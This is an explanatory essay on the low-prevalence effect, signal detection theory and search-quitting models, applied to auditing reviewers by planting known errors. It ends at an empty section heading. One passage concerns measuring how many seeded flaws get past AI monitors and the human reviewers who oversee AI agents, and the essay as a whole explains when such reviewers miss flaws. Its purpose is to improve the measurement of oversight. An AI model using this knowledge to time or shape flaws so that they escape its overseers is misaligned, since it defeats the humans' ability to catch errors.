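# The low-prevalence effect and what inserted errors can tell us about miss rates

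## Why inserting errors can change the miss rate being measured

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency of people searching for targets to miss a larger share of them when they are rarer. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner gave the best-known demonstration in 2005, using an imitation of airport baggage screening. Volunteers looked at cluttered images of overlapping objects and decided whether each contained a tool. The experiment varied how often tools appeared, but not how visible they were. Volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, about 16% when one image in ten did, and about 30% when one in a hundred did.

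In real screening jobs, targets are as rare as in the one-in-a-hundred condition, or rarer. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the share of cases with a target well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport bag checks, while laboratory studies of search usually use a 50% baseline.

Auditors commonly estimate a reviewer's miss rate by planting known errors in the material being reviewed and counting how many the reviewer catches. But planting errors makes errors more common. If people miss a smaller share of errors when there are more to find, the measured miss rate will be lower than the reviewer's usual one.

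### Misses, false alarms and prevalence

A reviewer looks at items one at a time and calls each one flawed or sound. Calling a flawed item flawed is a hit, and calling it sound is a miss. Calling a sound item flawed is a false alarm, and calling it sound is a correct rejection. The miss rate is the share of flawed items that the reviewer calls sound, and the hit rate is one minus the miss rate. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer calls flawed. Prevalence is the share of all items that are flawed.

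The miss rate is the share of flawed items that a reviewer misses, so its definition does not tie it to prevalence. A reviewer could miss 20% of flaws whether there were 500 of them or 10. The low-prevalence effect is the empirical finding that people tend to miss a larger share when flaws are rare. It is easy to confuse with the fact that most alarms are false when targets are rare, which is a matter of arithmetic and holds for any detector.

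Suppose a reviewer has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% at any prevalence. If 500 of 1,000 items are flawed, the reviewer raises 400 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so 94% of the alarms are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 are flawed, there are 8 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so 14% are correct. The miss rate is 20% in both cases. Most alarms in breast screening are also false. *Frequency and characteristics of contralateral breast abnormalities following recall at screening mammography* describes a programme in which 130,338 women had a mammogram, radiologists recalled 3,995 of them, and 905 of those had cancer. Only 22.7% of the recalls were correct, even though the 3,090 women recalled without cancer were only about 2.4% of everyone screened. These figures don't show how many cancers the radiologists missed, which is what the low-prevalence effect concerns.

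### Sensitivity and criterion

A miss rate can rise because the reviewer has become worse at telling flawed items from sound ones, or because the reviewer now wants more evidence before calling an item flawed. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, distinguishes these two causes. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) describe the model in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. Each item gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. Flawed items look more suspicious on average, but some sound items look more suspicious than some flawed ones. The reviewer calls an item flawed when the impression passes a cut-off, called the criterion.

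Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression from flawed items and the average impression from sound ones, in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between those averages. Both follow from the hit rate and the false alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion p of the area below it, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. In Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example, the hit rate is 0.9332 and the false alarm rate is 0.3085, so the z values are 1.5 and −0.5, which gives d′ = 2 and c = −0.5. A negative c means a readiness to say "flawed", while a positive c means a reluctance to say it, with more misses and fewer false alarms.

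The table gives invented counts for one reviewer working through two batches of 1,000 items.

| | 500 flawed, 500 sound | 100 flawed, 900 sound |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 420 | 69 |
| Misses | 80 | 31 |
| False alarms | 80 | 60 |
| Correct rejections | 420 | 840 |
| Miss rate | 16% | 31% |
| False alarm rate | 16% | 6.7% |
| d′ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| c | 0 | 0.5 |

The miss rate nearly doubles from the left column to the right, but d′ does not change. The reviewer can still tell flawed items from sound ones as well as before but has become more reluctant to call an item flawed, which is why the false alarm rate falls as the miss rate rises. If the false alarm rate had also risen to 31%, c would have stayed at 0 and d′ would have dropped to about 1. The share of correct decisions is a poor guide to the miss rate here. It rises from 84% to 91% because a reviewer who rarely calls anything flawed easily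 gets sound items right.

In visual search, the low-prevalence effect seems to be mostly a shift in criterion, as in the table. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low prevalence (1% to 30%, mostly 2% to 5%) and one near 50%. The criterion was stricter at low prevalence by 1.80 between-participant standard deviations, a very large shift. Sensitivity differed by 0.13 on the same scale, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The direction of the criterion shift is hard to doubt, but 1.80 may well be too high. Smaller studies reported bigger shifts, a common sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. If the rise in the miss rate from 7% to 30% in the 2005 experiment came entirely from a stricter criterion, then c went up by about 0.95.

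The measure d′ is independent of the criterion only if the impressions from flawed and sound items are both normally distributed with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-spread assumption particularly suspect, and yes-or-no decisions alone are not enough to test it. If the spreads differ, changing only the criterion will change d′.

Small samples, which are likely when targets are rare, cause another problem for d′. A hit rate of exactly 1 has an infinite z, so analysts commonly replace it with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of flawed items. A reviewer who finds 5 flaws out of 5 then gets a hit rate of 0.90, and one who finds 50 out of 50 gets 0.99. If their false alarm rates are equal, their d′ values differ by about one unit even though both reviewers found every flaw.

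### Seeding and experienced prevalence

Seeding is the practice of inserting known flaws into items under review to count how many the reviewer catches. Software engineers began using it in the 1970s, planting bugs in programs and using the share that testers missed to estimate how many real bugs remained. Gerald Weinberg, who proposed planting bugs to train and evaluate programmers, borrowed the idea from radar surveillance, where operators watched a screen for eight hours at a stretch for rare events. The radar system fed them artificial events, partly to measure their performance and partly to keep them alert. If the artificial events do keep operators alert, the measured performance may differ from how they would perform without those events.

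AI has brought new uses for inserted errors. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers injected 90 mistakes into 15 scientific papers to measure what share an AI checker would flag. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers; the best AI system caught 71 and the worst 30. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies report the share of seeded flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers who oversee AI agents.

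Seeding makes flaws more common in what a reviewer sees. For example, a reviewer is due to check 1,000 AI outputs, of which 5 are flawed, so the natural prevalence is 0.5%. An auditor then puts a flaw into each of 50 sound outputs, a seeding rate of 5%. The batch now holds 55 flawed outputs, so the experienced prevalence, meaning how common flaws are in everything the reviewer sees, is 5.5%. The reviewer now meets a flaw about once every 18 outputs instead of once every 200.

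The prevalence that matters is the share of flawed outputs among those the reviewer sees. Suppose an AI monitor screens the same outputs first and passes on 90% of the flawed ones and 5% of the sound ones. Adding the 50 seeds then raises the flawed share of what the reviewer sees from about 8% to about 51%. A seeding rate that is low across the whole batch can therefore bring the prevalence the reviewer faces close to the 50% used in the laboratory.

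### Flaws left in the batch and misses in ordinary work

Suppose the reviewer catches 40 of the 50 inserted errors, a miss rate of 20%. How the auditor can use that figure depends on what they wanted to know.

One possible aim is to learn how many natural flaws are still in this batch. Besides catching 40 seeds, the reviewer has flagged 4 outputs with natural flaws, which the auditor confirms. If the reviewer catches natural flaws at the same rate as seeds, the batch started with 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 of them, and one is left. (The 10 missed seeds do no harm, since the auditor knows where they are.) This estimate is rough because there are so few natural flaws. At a miss rate of 20%, a reviewer facing 5 flaws would catch them all about a third of the time.

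The low-prevalence effect probably distorts this estimate little, because the reviewer looked for seeds and natural flaws in the same pass, at the same experienced prevalence and presumably with the same criterion. Any change in vigilance caused by the seeding would have affected the detection of both.

The estimate requires seeds that are as hard to find as natural flaws. In a scaled-up version of the example, with 10,000 outputs, 50 natural flaws and 500 seeds, the reviewer might catch 400 seeds (80%) but only 25 natural flaws (50%) because the seeds are too easy. The auditor would then divide 25 by 0.8, estimate that there were about 31 natural flaws in total, and conclude that about 6 remain, when 25 actually do.

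The seeds also have to be of the same kinds as the real errors. In Litvak's test, every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, made by deleting information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. A test that only altered statements would not have revealed that weakness. Litvak acknowledges that it is unknown how the planted errors compare with the errors in real papers, and the same doubt applies to most sets of seeds.

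The low-prevalence effect can also return when the inserted errors differ in kind from the natural ones. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe earlier baggage-search work in which people found a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently, but a water bottle present in 44% of the bags did not make them more likely to find a gun present in 1%. So if an auditor inserts only invented citations and the natural errors are all in arithmetic, the reviewer may treat invented citations as common and arithmetic errors as rare, even within the same batch.

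An auditor may instead want the miss rate in ordinary work, when nobody has inserted errors. This is surely the more common aim. A company that publishes the figure proposed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* would be inviting the public to judge its everyday oversight, not one seeded batch. The low-prevalence effect matters here because the auditor measured the 20% miss rate at a prevalence of 5.5% and wants to apply it at 0.5%.

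Suppose that d′ stays fixed and that c rises by 0.5 once the seeds are gone, roughly half the rise implied by the 2005 experiment. (The 0.5 is a guess, used only for illustration.) The miss rate then goes from 20% to about 37%. Over 100,000 ordinary outputs with 500 natural flaws, the auditor would expect 100 flaws to get through, but about 183 would. Even perfectly realistic seeds would not prevent this error, because it comes from the number of seeds.

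Chen and Howe's experiments give some direct evidence that inserted targets change how people treat the other items. Their volunteers looked for a letter T in images of visual noise, 4% of which contained one. In one condition, two people read each image independently. In the other, one person read each image, and added images known to contain a T raised prevalence to 44%. Chen and Howe scored only the original images. Hits were more frequent in the condition with added images, and false alarms probably were too; a second experiment with imitation tumours showed both increases. With the added images, people in the first experiment also searched longer before answering that there was no T, averaging 22.8 seconds rather than 13.5. This pattern is what a looser criterion would produce, but the conditions also differed in the rule for combining readers, and the volunteers knew about the added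 images and received feedback on them.

A seeded miss rate will understate the miss rate in ordinary review by more in some cases than in others. Caruso and colleagues found a larger criterion shift in studies that told people after every item whether they were right, and many working searchers get little such feedback. An auditor can also insert errors so rarely that prevalence barely changes. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) did this for *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, but they took nine months to insert 50 cancers into a hospital's screening work.

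## Theories of why rare targets are missed

Few auditors can spend nine months inserting errors one at a time. Most will insert enough errors to measure a miss rate quickly, then have to estimate what the rate would have been at natural prevalence. To do that, they need a theory of why people miss rare targets. In one theory, the reviewer weighs the odds that an item is flawed. In research on visual search, people also stop looking sooner when they seldom find anything. Bernard Koopman's theory of search effort, developed for the US Navy in the 1940s, offers a reason why stopping sooner might be sensible. These theories can lead to very different estimates of the miss rate for the same audit.

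### The ideal observer

In signal detection theory, the ideal observer is a decision maker who puts the criterion where it gives the best results in the long run. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) gives that position in terms of how common each kind of item is and how serious each kind of mistake is.

Let x be how suspicious an item looks, measured from the same midpoint as c. Flawed items then centre on +d′/2 and sound items on −d′/2. If both follow a normal curve with the same spread, an impression of x is e^(d′x) times as likely to come from a flawed item as from a sound one. Before looking, the reviewer knows that the odds of a flaw are p/(1 − p), where p is the prevalence. After looking, the odds are

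p/(1 − p) × e^(d′x)

If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the reviewer should call the item flawed whenever these odds are above 1. Solving for x gives the best criterion:

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

At a prevalence of 50%, the logarithm is zero, so the best criterion is the midpoint. The best criterion rises as flaws become rarer. The table shows the results for a reviewer with a d′ of 2.

| Prevalence | Best c | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
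|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 2.30 | 90% | 0.05% |

Missing 90% of flaws can be the policy that produces the fewest errors. Suppose a reviewer has 1,000 items, of which 10 are flawed. With c at 2.30, the reviewer makes about 9 misses and 0.5 false alarms, or 9.5 errors. With c at 0, the reviewer makes fewer than 2 misses but about 157 false alarms. Passing everything unread would produce 10 errors, so at this prevalence the ideal observer barely improves on not looking. Better evidence reduces misses a lot. With a d′ of 4, the ideal observer misses about 2% of flaws at a prevalence of 50% and 20% at a prevalence of 1%.

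In most real reviews a miss costs more than a false alarm. If it costs k times as much, the best criterion becomes

c = (ln[(1 − p)/p] − ln k) / d′

A reviewer for whom a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm (k = 99) should set the criterion, c, at the midpoint when 1% of items are flawed. If k is 10 and d′ is 2, the miss rate at the best criterion goes from under 2% at a prevalence of 50% to about 56% at 1%. Locke and Robinson note that prevalence and the relative harm of the two errors have additive effects on the criterion, so when d′ is 2, c rises by 2.30 between those two prevalences for any k. An auditor therefore doesn't need to know k to predict how far c will move, as long as k stays the same.

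People usually move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough, which psychologists call conservatism. Locke and Robinson found it when they re-analysed an experiment on telling a high tone from a low one. Correct answers to the high tone earned four times as much, so the best criterion was about −0.4, yet healthy volunteers averaged −0.13. The 2005 baggage experiment looks similar for prevalence. If the volunteers had a neutral criterion at 50%, their 7% miss rate implies a d′ of about 2.95. The best criterion at 1% would then have been 1.56 higher and the miss rate 53%. They actually missed 30%, which takes a rise of only 0.95, about 60% of the ideal one. (The neutral starting criterion is an assumption, and a different one would change the percentage.)

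People might be conservative because they misjudge how common the targets are, or because they follow a simpler rule than the ideal one. *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* compares a task in which people chose between two categories with one in which they set the criterion directly. They were more conservative when choosing between categories. Misjudged frequencies should have produced the same conservatism in both tasks, so this result suggests a poor decision rule. One candidate is probability matching, in which people give each answer about as often as it is correct. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 who flags 1% of items because 1% are flawed would miss about 68% of flaws, compared with 90% for an ideal observer.

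A reviewer who is somewhat conservative, stopping short of the optimal criterion, also makes few extra errors. In the example with 10 flaws in 1,000 items, setting c at 2.0 instead of 2.3 adds about a quarter of an error per 1,000 items. Nobody would notice that difference, so experience gives the reviewer little reason to move the criterion further.

People don't seem to shift their criterion by a fixed fraction of the ideal amount, which would have let an auditor use the formula with a discount. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* reports that people, autistic or not, ended up further from the best criterion when the images had lower contrast. Lower contrast weakens the evidence and so lowers d′, which calls for a larger shift, and people didn't shift far enough.

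The assumption that d′ stays fixed is also only approximately right. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, had 319 people judge which of two squares contained more dots, sometimes with a cue that one side was three times as likely to be correct. Measured d′ fell when this cue shifted the criterion. When the cue offered a larger reward instead, the criterion moved less and d′ fell less. This pattern could arise if people don't hold a shifted criterion steady, because variation in the criterion from item to item lowers measured d′ even if the evidence is unchanged.

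### Two thresholds in visual search

The ideal observer gets one impression of each item and then decides. That describes judging a single blood cell reasonably well, but a reviewer has to search a suitcase or a ten-page report and can miss a target without ever looking at it.

*The influence of visibility and prevalence rate on visual search* (Manavalan, Lee and Vilares, 2026) applied the ideal observer's reasoning to displays that people could see only in part. The same reasoning suggests why people might give up early. Suppose a reviewer has read 60% of a report, would have spotted any flaw in that part, and has found nothing. If half of all reports contain a flaw, there is still a 29% chance that this one does. If a tenth do, the chance is only 4%. To bring the chance down to 4% when half of reports are flawed, the reviewer would have to read about 96% of the report. A reviewer who always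 stops when the chance of a flaw falls to 4% would therefore miss about 4% of flaws when half the reports are flawed and 40% when a tenth are, even though they recognise flaws equally well in both cases.

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed that prevalence changes two thresholds. One is the criterion for deciding whether an item is a target. The other is the quitting threshold, the point at which a searcher who has found nothing stops looking. In their experiments, when targets were rarer, people used a stricter criterion and were quicker to answer that there was no target. Their sensitivity (d′) did not change, nor did the time they took to find a target. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that a shift in a single criterion could not explain this pattern.

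The two thresholds lead to different kinds of miss. In a search error, the searcher quits before looking at the target. In an identification error, the searcher looks at the target but mistakes it for something harmless. Researchers can tell the two errors apart by tracking eye movements.

Wolfe (2021), in *Guided Search 6.0*, turned this idea into a simulation of a person looking for, say, a letter T among Ls. One search goes as follows:

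1. Every 50 milliseconds, attention selects another letter, unless five are already under examination.
2. Evidence about each selected letter builds up, with a good deal of random noise, towards either a "target" bound or a "distractor" bound. Without the noise this would take 200 milliseconds.
3. If a letter reaches the target bound, the searcher answers "present" and the search is over. If it reaches the distractor bound, the searcher drops it and a new letter can take its place.
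4. Once the searcher has identified a first letter, a separate quitting signal starts to build up. If it reaches the quitting threshold before any letter reaches the target bound, the searcher answers "absent".

The searcher hardly remembers which letters it has rejected and may select them again. Because it can't tell when it has checked every letter, it needs the quitting signal to end the search.

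Both thresholds change with experience. After a correct "absent", the quitting threshold falls by one step, so the next search will be a little shorter. After a miss it rises by

1 / (2 × error goal × prevalence)

steps, where the error goal is the miss rate the searcher is willing to accept. Wolfe set the goal at 8%. A miss then raises the threshold by 12.5 steps at a prevalence of 50%, and by 62.5 steps at 10%.

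The size of the effect follows from this rule. In the long run the rises and falls have to balance. If false alarms are rare enough to ignore, they balance at a miss rate of

2 × error goal × (1 − prevalence)

With a goal of 8%, this rule gives a miss rate of 8% at a prevalence of 50%, about 14% at 10%, and about 16% at 1%. The miss rate under this rule can never be more than double what it is at 50%, but in the 2005 experiment the volunteers' miss rate was four times as high at low prevalence as at 50%.

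Leaving prevalence out of the rule would instead produce too many misses when targets are rare. If every miss raised the threshold by 12.5 steps, the miss rate would settle at 72% when a tenth of the displays had a target. At a prevalence of 1%, the threshold would fall about 99 steps between one target and the next, and even missing every target would not raise it enough to compensate. The searcher would end up barely looking. Real searchers must be somewhere in between, and Wolfe offers the simulation's settings as plausible values, not measured ones.

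The criterion changes by a similar process. Evidence about each letter builds up from a starting point between the two bounds. After a hit, the starting point moves one step closer to the target bound, and after a false alarm it moves 16 steps away. When targets are rare, few hits move it back towards the target bound, so it drifts towards the distractor bound and the searcher needs more evidence to call a letter a target. Wolfe found that the simulation reproduced the human pattern only when it included both kinds of adjustment.

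The simulation is also relevant to the assumption that impressions of flawed and sound items have the same spread. Wolfe reports that in baggage screening and radiology, when z(false alarm rate) falls by 1, z(hit rate) falls by only about 0.6. If the spreads were equal, both would fall by the same amount. Working screeners would therefore lose fewer hits for a given drop in false alarms than the standard formula implies.

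A more basic problem is that the quitting rule requires searchers to find out about their misses. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* (Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious, 2022) points out that people outside the laboratory may know only about the targets they find. Overlooking a flaw feels the same as correctly finding nothing. Becker and colleagues suggested that people learn when to quit from how long it takes them to find targets. They tested this by secretly introducing targets near where a person was looking, controlling when each one appeared, and found that the average time to find a target affected how long people searched before giving up. If the errors inserted in an audit are easier to find than natural ones, reviewers could learn to stop too soon.

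Some recent results don't fit the two-threshold model well. *No stone unturned* describes an interactive search task that recorded how much of each display people uncovered. People missed more targets when targets were rare, but they didn't search for less time. The data were about ten times more likely if prevalence had no effect on how much they uncovered than if it had one. Giving up early therefore can't have been the main cause of misses in that task. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports that people watching a continuous display missed more of the rarer targets but made no fewer false alarms, which a stricter criterion should have reduced. However, the average session had only about one to six false alarms, so there may have been too few to show a drop.

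### Starting point and rate

Many psychologists model all decisions, including ones that involve no search, as evidence building up until it reaches one of two bounds. In such models, prevalence could affect the starting point, as in Guided Search 6, or how fast the evidence builds up.

A shift in the starting point alone can produce a large effect. Suppose a reviewer takes the prevalence into account from the start and examines each output until 95% sure that it is flawed or 95% sure that it is sound. If half the outputs are flawed, the reviewer misses 5% of the flaws. If 100 of 1,000 are flawed, the reviewer passes about 944 outputs, and 5% of those are flawed, so the reviewer misses about 47 of the 100 flaws. If only 10 are flawed, the reviewer is already 99% sure that each output is sound and passes them all without looking.

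Prevalence might instead change the rate at which evidence accumulates, so that the same sight counts for less towards "flawed" when flaws are rare. This difference affects how much slowing reviewers down would help. A shifted starting point adds a fixed bias that matters less as the reviewer gathers more evidence, whereas a changed rate keeps biasing the decision for as long as the reviewer looks.

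Zheng and colleagues note that researchers have modelled the effect of advance information both as a shift in starting point and as a change in how evidence accumulates, and the evidence is divided. In *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes*, novices and pathologists looked for blast cells, immature blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. A cue that the next image was likely to show one moved their starting point slightly towards "blast". *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation* instead attributes the shift in bias to a change in evidence accumulation, based on a task in which people had to detect figures that appeared for 40 milliseconds.

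### Checking as a use of time

None of these models includes the value of the reviewer's time. But *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* notes that deciding when to stop looking involves weighing the time saved against the risk of missing something. Koopman worked out how to divide a limited amount of searching among places where a target might be, and Lijo (2026) applied the result to people who check drafts written by AI in *Counting the Bandages*.

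In Lijo's model, a draft contains a flaw with probability q, which is the prevalence. If there is a flaw, the checker needs κ minutes on average to find it, and the chance of still not having found it after V minutes is e^(−V/κ). A flaw the checker finds takes R minutes to repair. One that escapes costs somebody L minutes later on. The expected total cost of a draft, in minutes, is

V + q × [R × (1 − e^(−V/κ)) + L × e^(−V/κ)]

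More checking adds to the first term and reduces the second. The total is lowest when one more minute of checking saves exactly one minute of expected later cost, which happens when

e^(−V/κ) = q†/q, where q† = κ/(L − R)

The best checking time is therefore V = κ ln(q/q†) when q is above q†. Below that level, checking is not worth the time it takes, so the best checking time is zero.

The miss rate is e^(−V/κ), the chance of not finding a flaw that is there. The best miss rate is q†/q, so it is inversely proportional to prevalence. Lijo's example has κ = 5, R = 10 and L = 600, meaning that ten hours are lost when a flaw escapes. This gives a q† of about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts are flawed, the checker should spend about 12 minutes on each and will miss 8.5% of the flaws. If 1% are flawed, the checker should spend about 50 seconds on each and will miss 85%.

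Twelve minutes of checking gives a good chance of finding a flaw, which is worthwhile when one draft in ten has one but not when one in a hundred does. The checker has not become careless, and an undetected flaw is just as serious as before. In both cases, 0.85% of all drafts go out with an undetected flaw. Lijo concludes that, until AI is good enough not to need checking, better AI makes the work faster without making the result more accurate.

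The model simplifies by assuming that checkers never raise false alarms, that each draft has at most one flaw that matters, and that the checker decides in advance how long to look. Lijo shows that if the checker instead stops at the first flaw, the miss rate at a prevalence of 10% changes little, to 7.7%. Changing the assumption about how quickly flaws turn up matters more, because the exact formula then fails. The general prediction that someone who expects fewer flaws will never check for longer still holds.

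People may not allocate their time this well. For the conference abstract *Excessive Searching in Visual Search*, Hunt, Nowakowska, Lin and colleagues (2023) had people look for a tilted line among distractors that made it easier or harder to spot. Sensible searchers would have searched longer where extra time improved their accuracy more, but Hunt and colleagues found no relationship between the two. Lijo's test used an AI reviewer, which tended to check either everything or nothing.

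The idea that stakes matter has better support. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduce the low-prevalence effect. But the ideal observer would also respond to rewards, by lowering the criterion, so this result doesn't show that people are trying to save time.

### Converting a seeded miss rate

Consider again the audit in which natural prevalence is 0.5%, seeding raises it to 5.5%, and the reviewer misses 20% of the inserted errors. The theories give these predictions for the reviewer's ordinary miss rate:

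| Theory | Predicted miss rate at 0.5% | What the prediction requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer, d′ = 2 | 65% | The false alarm rate, to calculate d′ |
| Ideal observer, d′ = 3 | 49% | The false alarm rate, to calculate d′ |
| Guided Search 6 quitting rule | 21% | A fixed error goal and feedback about misses |
| Optimal checking | 100% | Fixed stakes and a fixed value of time |

The ideal observer model gives the most usable formula: the criterion, c, should rise by the change in ln[(1 − p)/p] divided by d′. Here that change is 2.45, so c rises by 1.22 if d′ is 2. The auditor can calculate d′ from the seeded batch, where a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 12% would give a d′ of 2. The costs of the two kinds of error cancel out. The full shift predicts an ordinary miss rate of 65%, which is probably too high because people shift their criterion less than the ideal observer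 does. If the reviewer makes only 60% of the ideal shift, as the volunteers in 2005 may have done, the ordinary miss rate is about 46%. That fraction has to be estimated from experiments, and it probably depends on how clear the evidence is.

Because misses depend on two thresholds, no formula based only on hits and false alarms can predict how the miss rate will change when seeding stops. Two reviewers could both miss 20% of the seeds, one by skimming and the other by demanding too much evidence, and their miss rates could rise by different amounts once the seeds are gone. An auditor can get some idea of which threshold has moved without knowing where the natural flaws are. If, after seeding stops, the reviewer spends less time on the outputs they pass, the quitting threshold has probably fallen. If the time stays the same but they flag fewer sound outputs, the criterion has probably become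 stricter.

The optimal-checking theory has the simplest and most fragile formula. A miss rate of 20% at a prevalence of 5.5% implies that q† is 1.1%. Natural prevalence is below that, so a reviewer who knew the natural prevalence would stop checking altogether. But q† depends on how much harm a missed flaw does and how much the reviewer's time is worth. In Lijo's example, if a missed flaw wastes 100 hours instead of ten, the miss rate at a prevalence of 1% falls from 85% to about 8%. A deadline that makes the reviewer's time more valuable has the opposite effect. On this theory, a miss rate measured in a quiet week wouldn't apply to a busy one, even if prevalence stayed the same.

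A reviewer who knows that someone is counting missed seeds may have more to lose from a miss than usual, and so a reason to check for longer regardless of how common flaws are. Correcting for prevalence would not remove that difference. However, the ideal observer and the optimal checker both act on the prevalence they believe to be true. If the reviewer never notices that flaws have become more common, these two theories predict no change in behaviour, so under them the seeded miss rate needs no correction for prevalence.

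## Laboratory experiments on visual search

The ideal observer, the two-threshold model and the optimal checker all miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They differ in how steeply the miss rate rises as prevalence falls and in what goes wrong during the search. Laboratory experiments can test both, because the experimenter knows where every target is, sets the prevalence exactly, and can record when people answer and where they look.

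Older research on vigilance found that people who keep watch for rare signals often miss them. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that those signals were fleeting, whereas a mammogram or an X-ray of a bag stays on the screen for as long as the person wants to look.

### How large the effect is

After the 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and several colleagues tried more realistic imitations of X-rayed bags in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007). People again missed far more targets when targets were rare. Their sensitivity hardly changed, so Wolfe and his colleagues attributed the extra misses to a stricter criterion. In *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010) write that people can miss 30% to 40% of targets when only 1% or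 2% of displays contain one. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists experiments that found the effect with letters, driving hazards, moving displays, mammograms and skin lesions, and even with a horizontal line among vertical ones, which people normally spot at once.

Caruso and colleagues calculated an average shift of 1.80 standard deviations, but the shift varied widely across studies. They estimate that a new study would probably find a shift between 0.1 and 3.5. They found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, between searches with and without a time limit, or between medical and other images.

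Horowitz's earlier meta-analysis, *Prevalence in visual search* (2017), covered 37 comparisons from 13 publications. It also attributed the effect to the criterion rather than to sensitivity. But Horowitz found smaller shifts with imitation baggage and larger ones with simple shapes. Caruso and colleagues suspect this difference arose because some publications contributed several related comparisons, which Horowitz may have treated as independent. They had too few studies of shapes to settle the question.

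The figure of 1.80 is measured in standard deviations between people, so an auditor can't put it directly into the formula for c. The size of the shift in c depends on how much people's criteria vary. If the standard deviation of c is 0.3, the shift is 0.54, and if it is 0.5, the shift is 0.9.

The way researchers handle perfect scores may also inflate the criterion shift. Caruso and colleagues made the usual correction, which counts zero misses or zero false alarms as half of one. If a searcher makes no mistakes in 200 displays, half of them with a target, the corrected hit rate is 99.5% and the corrected false alarm rate is 0.5%, so c is 0. If the same searcher makes no mistakes in 1,000 displays, 20 of them with a target, the corrected rates are 97.5% and 0.05%, and c is about 0.66. The criterion appears much stricter and d′ barely changes, although the searcher has done nothing differently.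 Few real searchers are perfect, but false alarms in these experiments are often so rare that many people make none, so the correction could account for some of the reported shift. It can't account for the rise in the miss rate, which researchers calculate without the correction.

### How misses rise as prevalence falls

For an audit, the shape of the curve relating miss rate to prevalence matters as much as the size of the effect. Most experiments compare a prevalence of 50% with one of a few per cent, but an auditor may need to compare 5.5% with 0.5%.

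The 2005 search for tools and a 2007 replication each used three prevalence levels. In the replication, Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, volunteers looked for a tool among up to 17 other objects, such as toys, birds and fruit, and were not told whether their answers were right. The table gives the miss rates alongside the natural logarithm of the odds against a target, which determines the ideal observer's criterion.

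| Prevalence | Log of the odds against a target | Miss rate, 2005 experiment | Miss rate, 2007 replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 7% | 10% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 16% | 19% |
| 2% | 3.9 | – | 31% |
| 1% | 4.6 | 30% | – |

Lowering prevalence from 10% to 1% or 2% reduced detection about as much as lowering it from 50% to 10%, although the change was far smaller in percentage points. In both experiments, z(hit rate) fell by about 0.2 for each unit on the logarithmic scale. The ideal observer's curve has the same general shape. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers made about three-quarters of the ideal shift between 50% and 2% prevalence, somewhat more than the 60% estimated for the 2005 experiment.

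Caruso and colleagues report a roughly linear relationship instead. Across their 62 comparisons, the criterion shift grew by about 0.054 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference between the two prevalences. If that held everywhere, going from 5.5% to 0.5% would add only 0.27 standard deviations, a small fraction of the average shift. On the logarithmic scale, the same step is almost as large as the one from 50% to 5.5%. An auditor who relied on the linear relationship could wrongly conclude that removing the seeds would have little effect.

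The logarithmic curve seems the better guide. It is hard to tell apart from a straight line in the meta-analysis, because all the comparisons had gaps of 25 to 48 points, mostly near the top of that range. The two experiments in the table followed the same people as prevalence fell through several levels, although they were small and used similar tasks. If their rate of 0.2 also held below 1%, a reviewer who missed 20% of flaws at 5.5% prevalence would miss about 36% at 0.5%.

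Few laboratory studies have tested a prevalence below 1%, because they would need thousands of displays to show a handful of targets. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs avoided this problem by using data from a phone game in which players inspect imitation X-rays of luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of items that appeared in more than 1% of bags but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. This drop is much steeper than the laboratory curve would give. However, the players were looking for many kinds of contraband at once, so they may have failed to recognise items they had hardly ever seen. The data therefore don't show how often people would miss a familiar kind of target that became that rare.

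When Wolfe and Van Wert put a target in 98% of bags, people raised more false alarms than at lower prevalence. In their second experiment, prevalence rose and fell smoothly over 1,000 displays. People's criterion for reporting a target changed with it, and so did the time they took to answer that there was no target. People evidently adjust to prevalence gradually and continually, so a reviewer's miss rate could start to change soon after an auditor begins or stops inserting flaws.

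### Misses that people could correct

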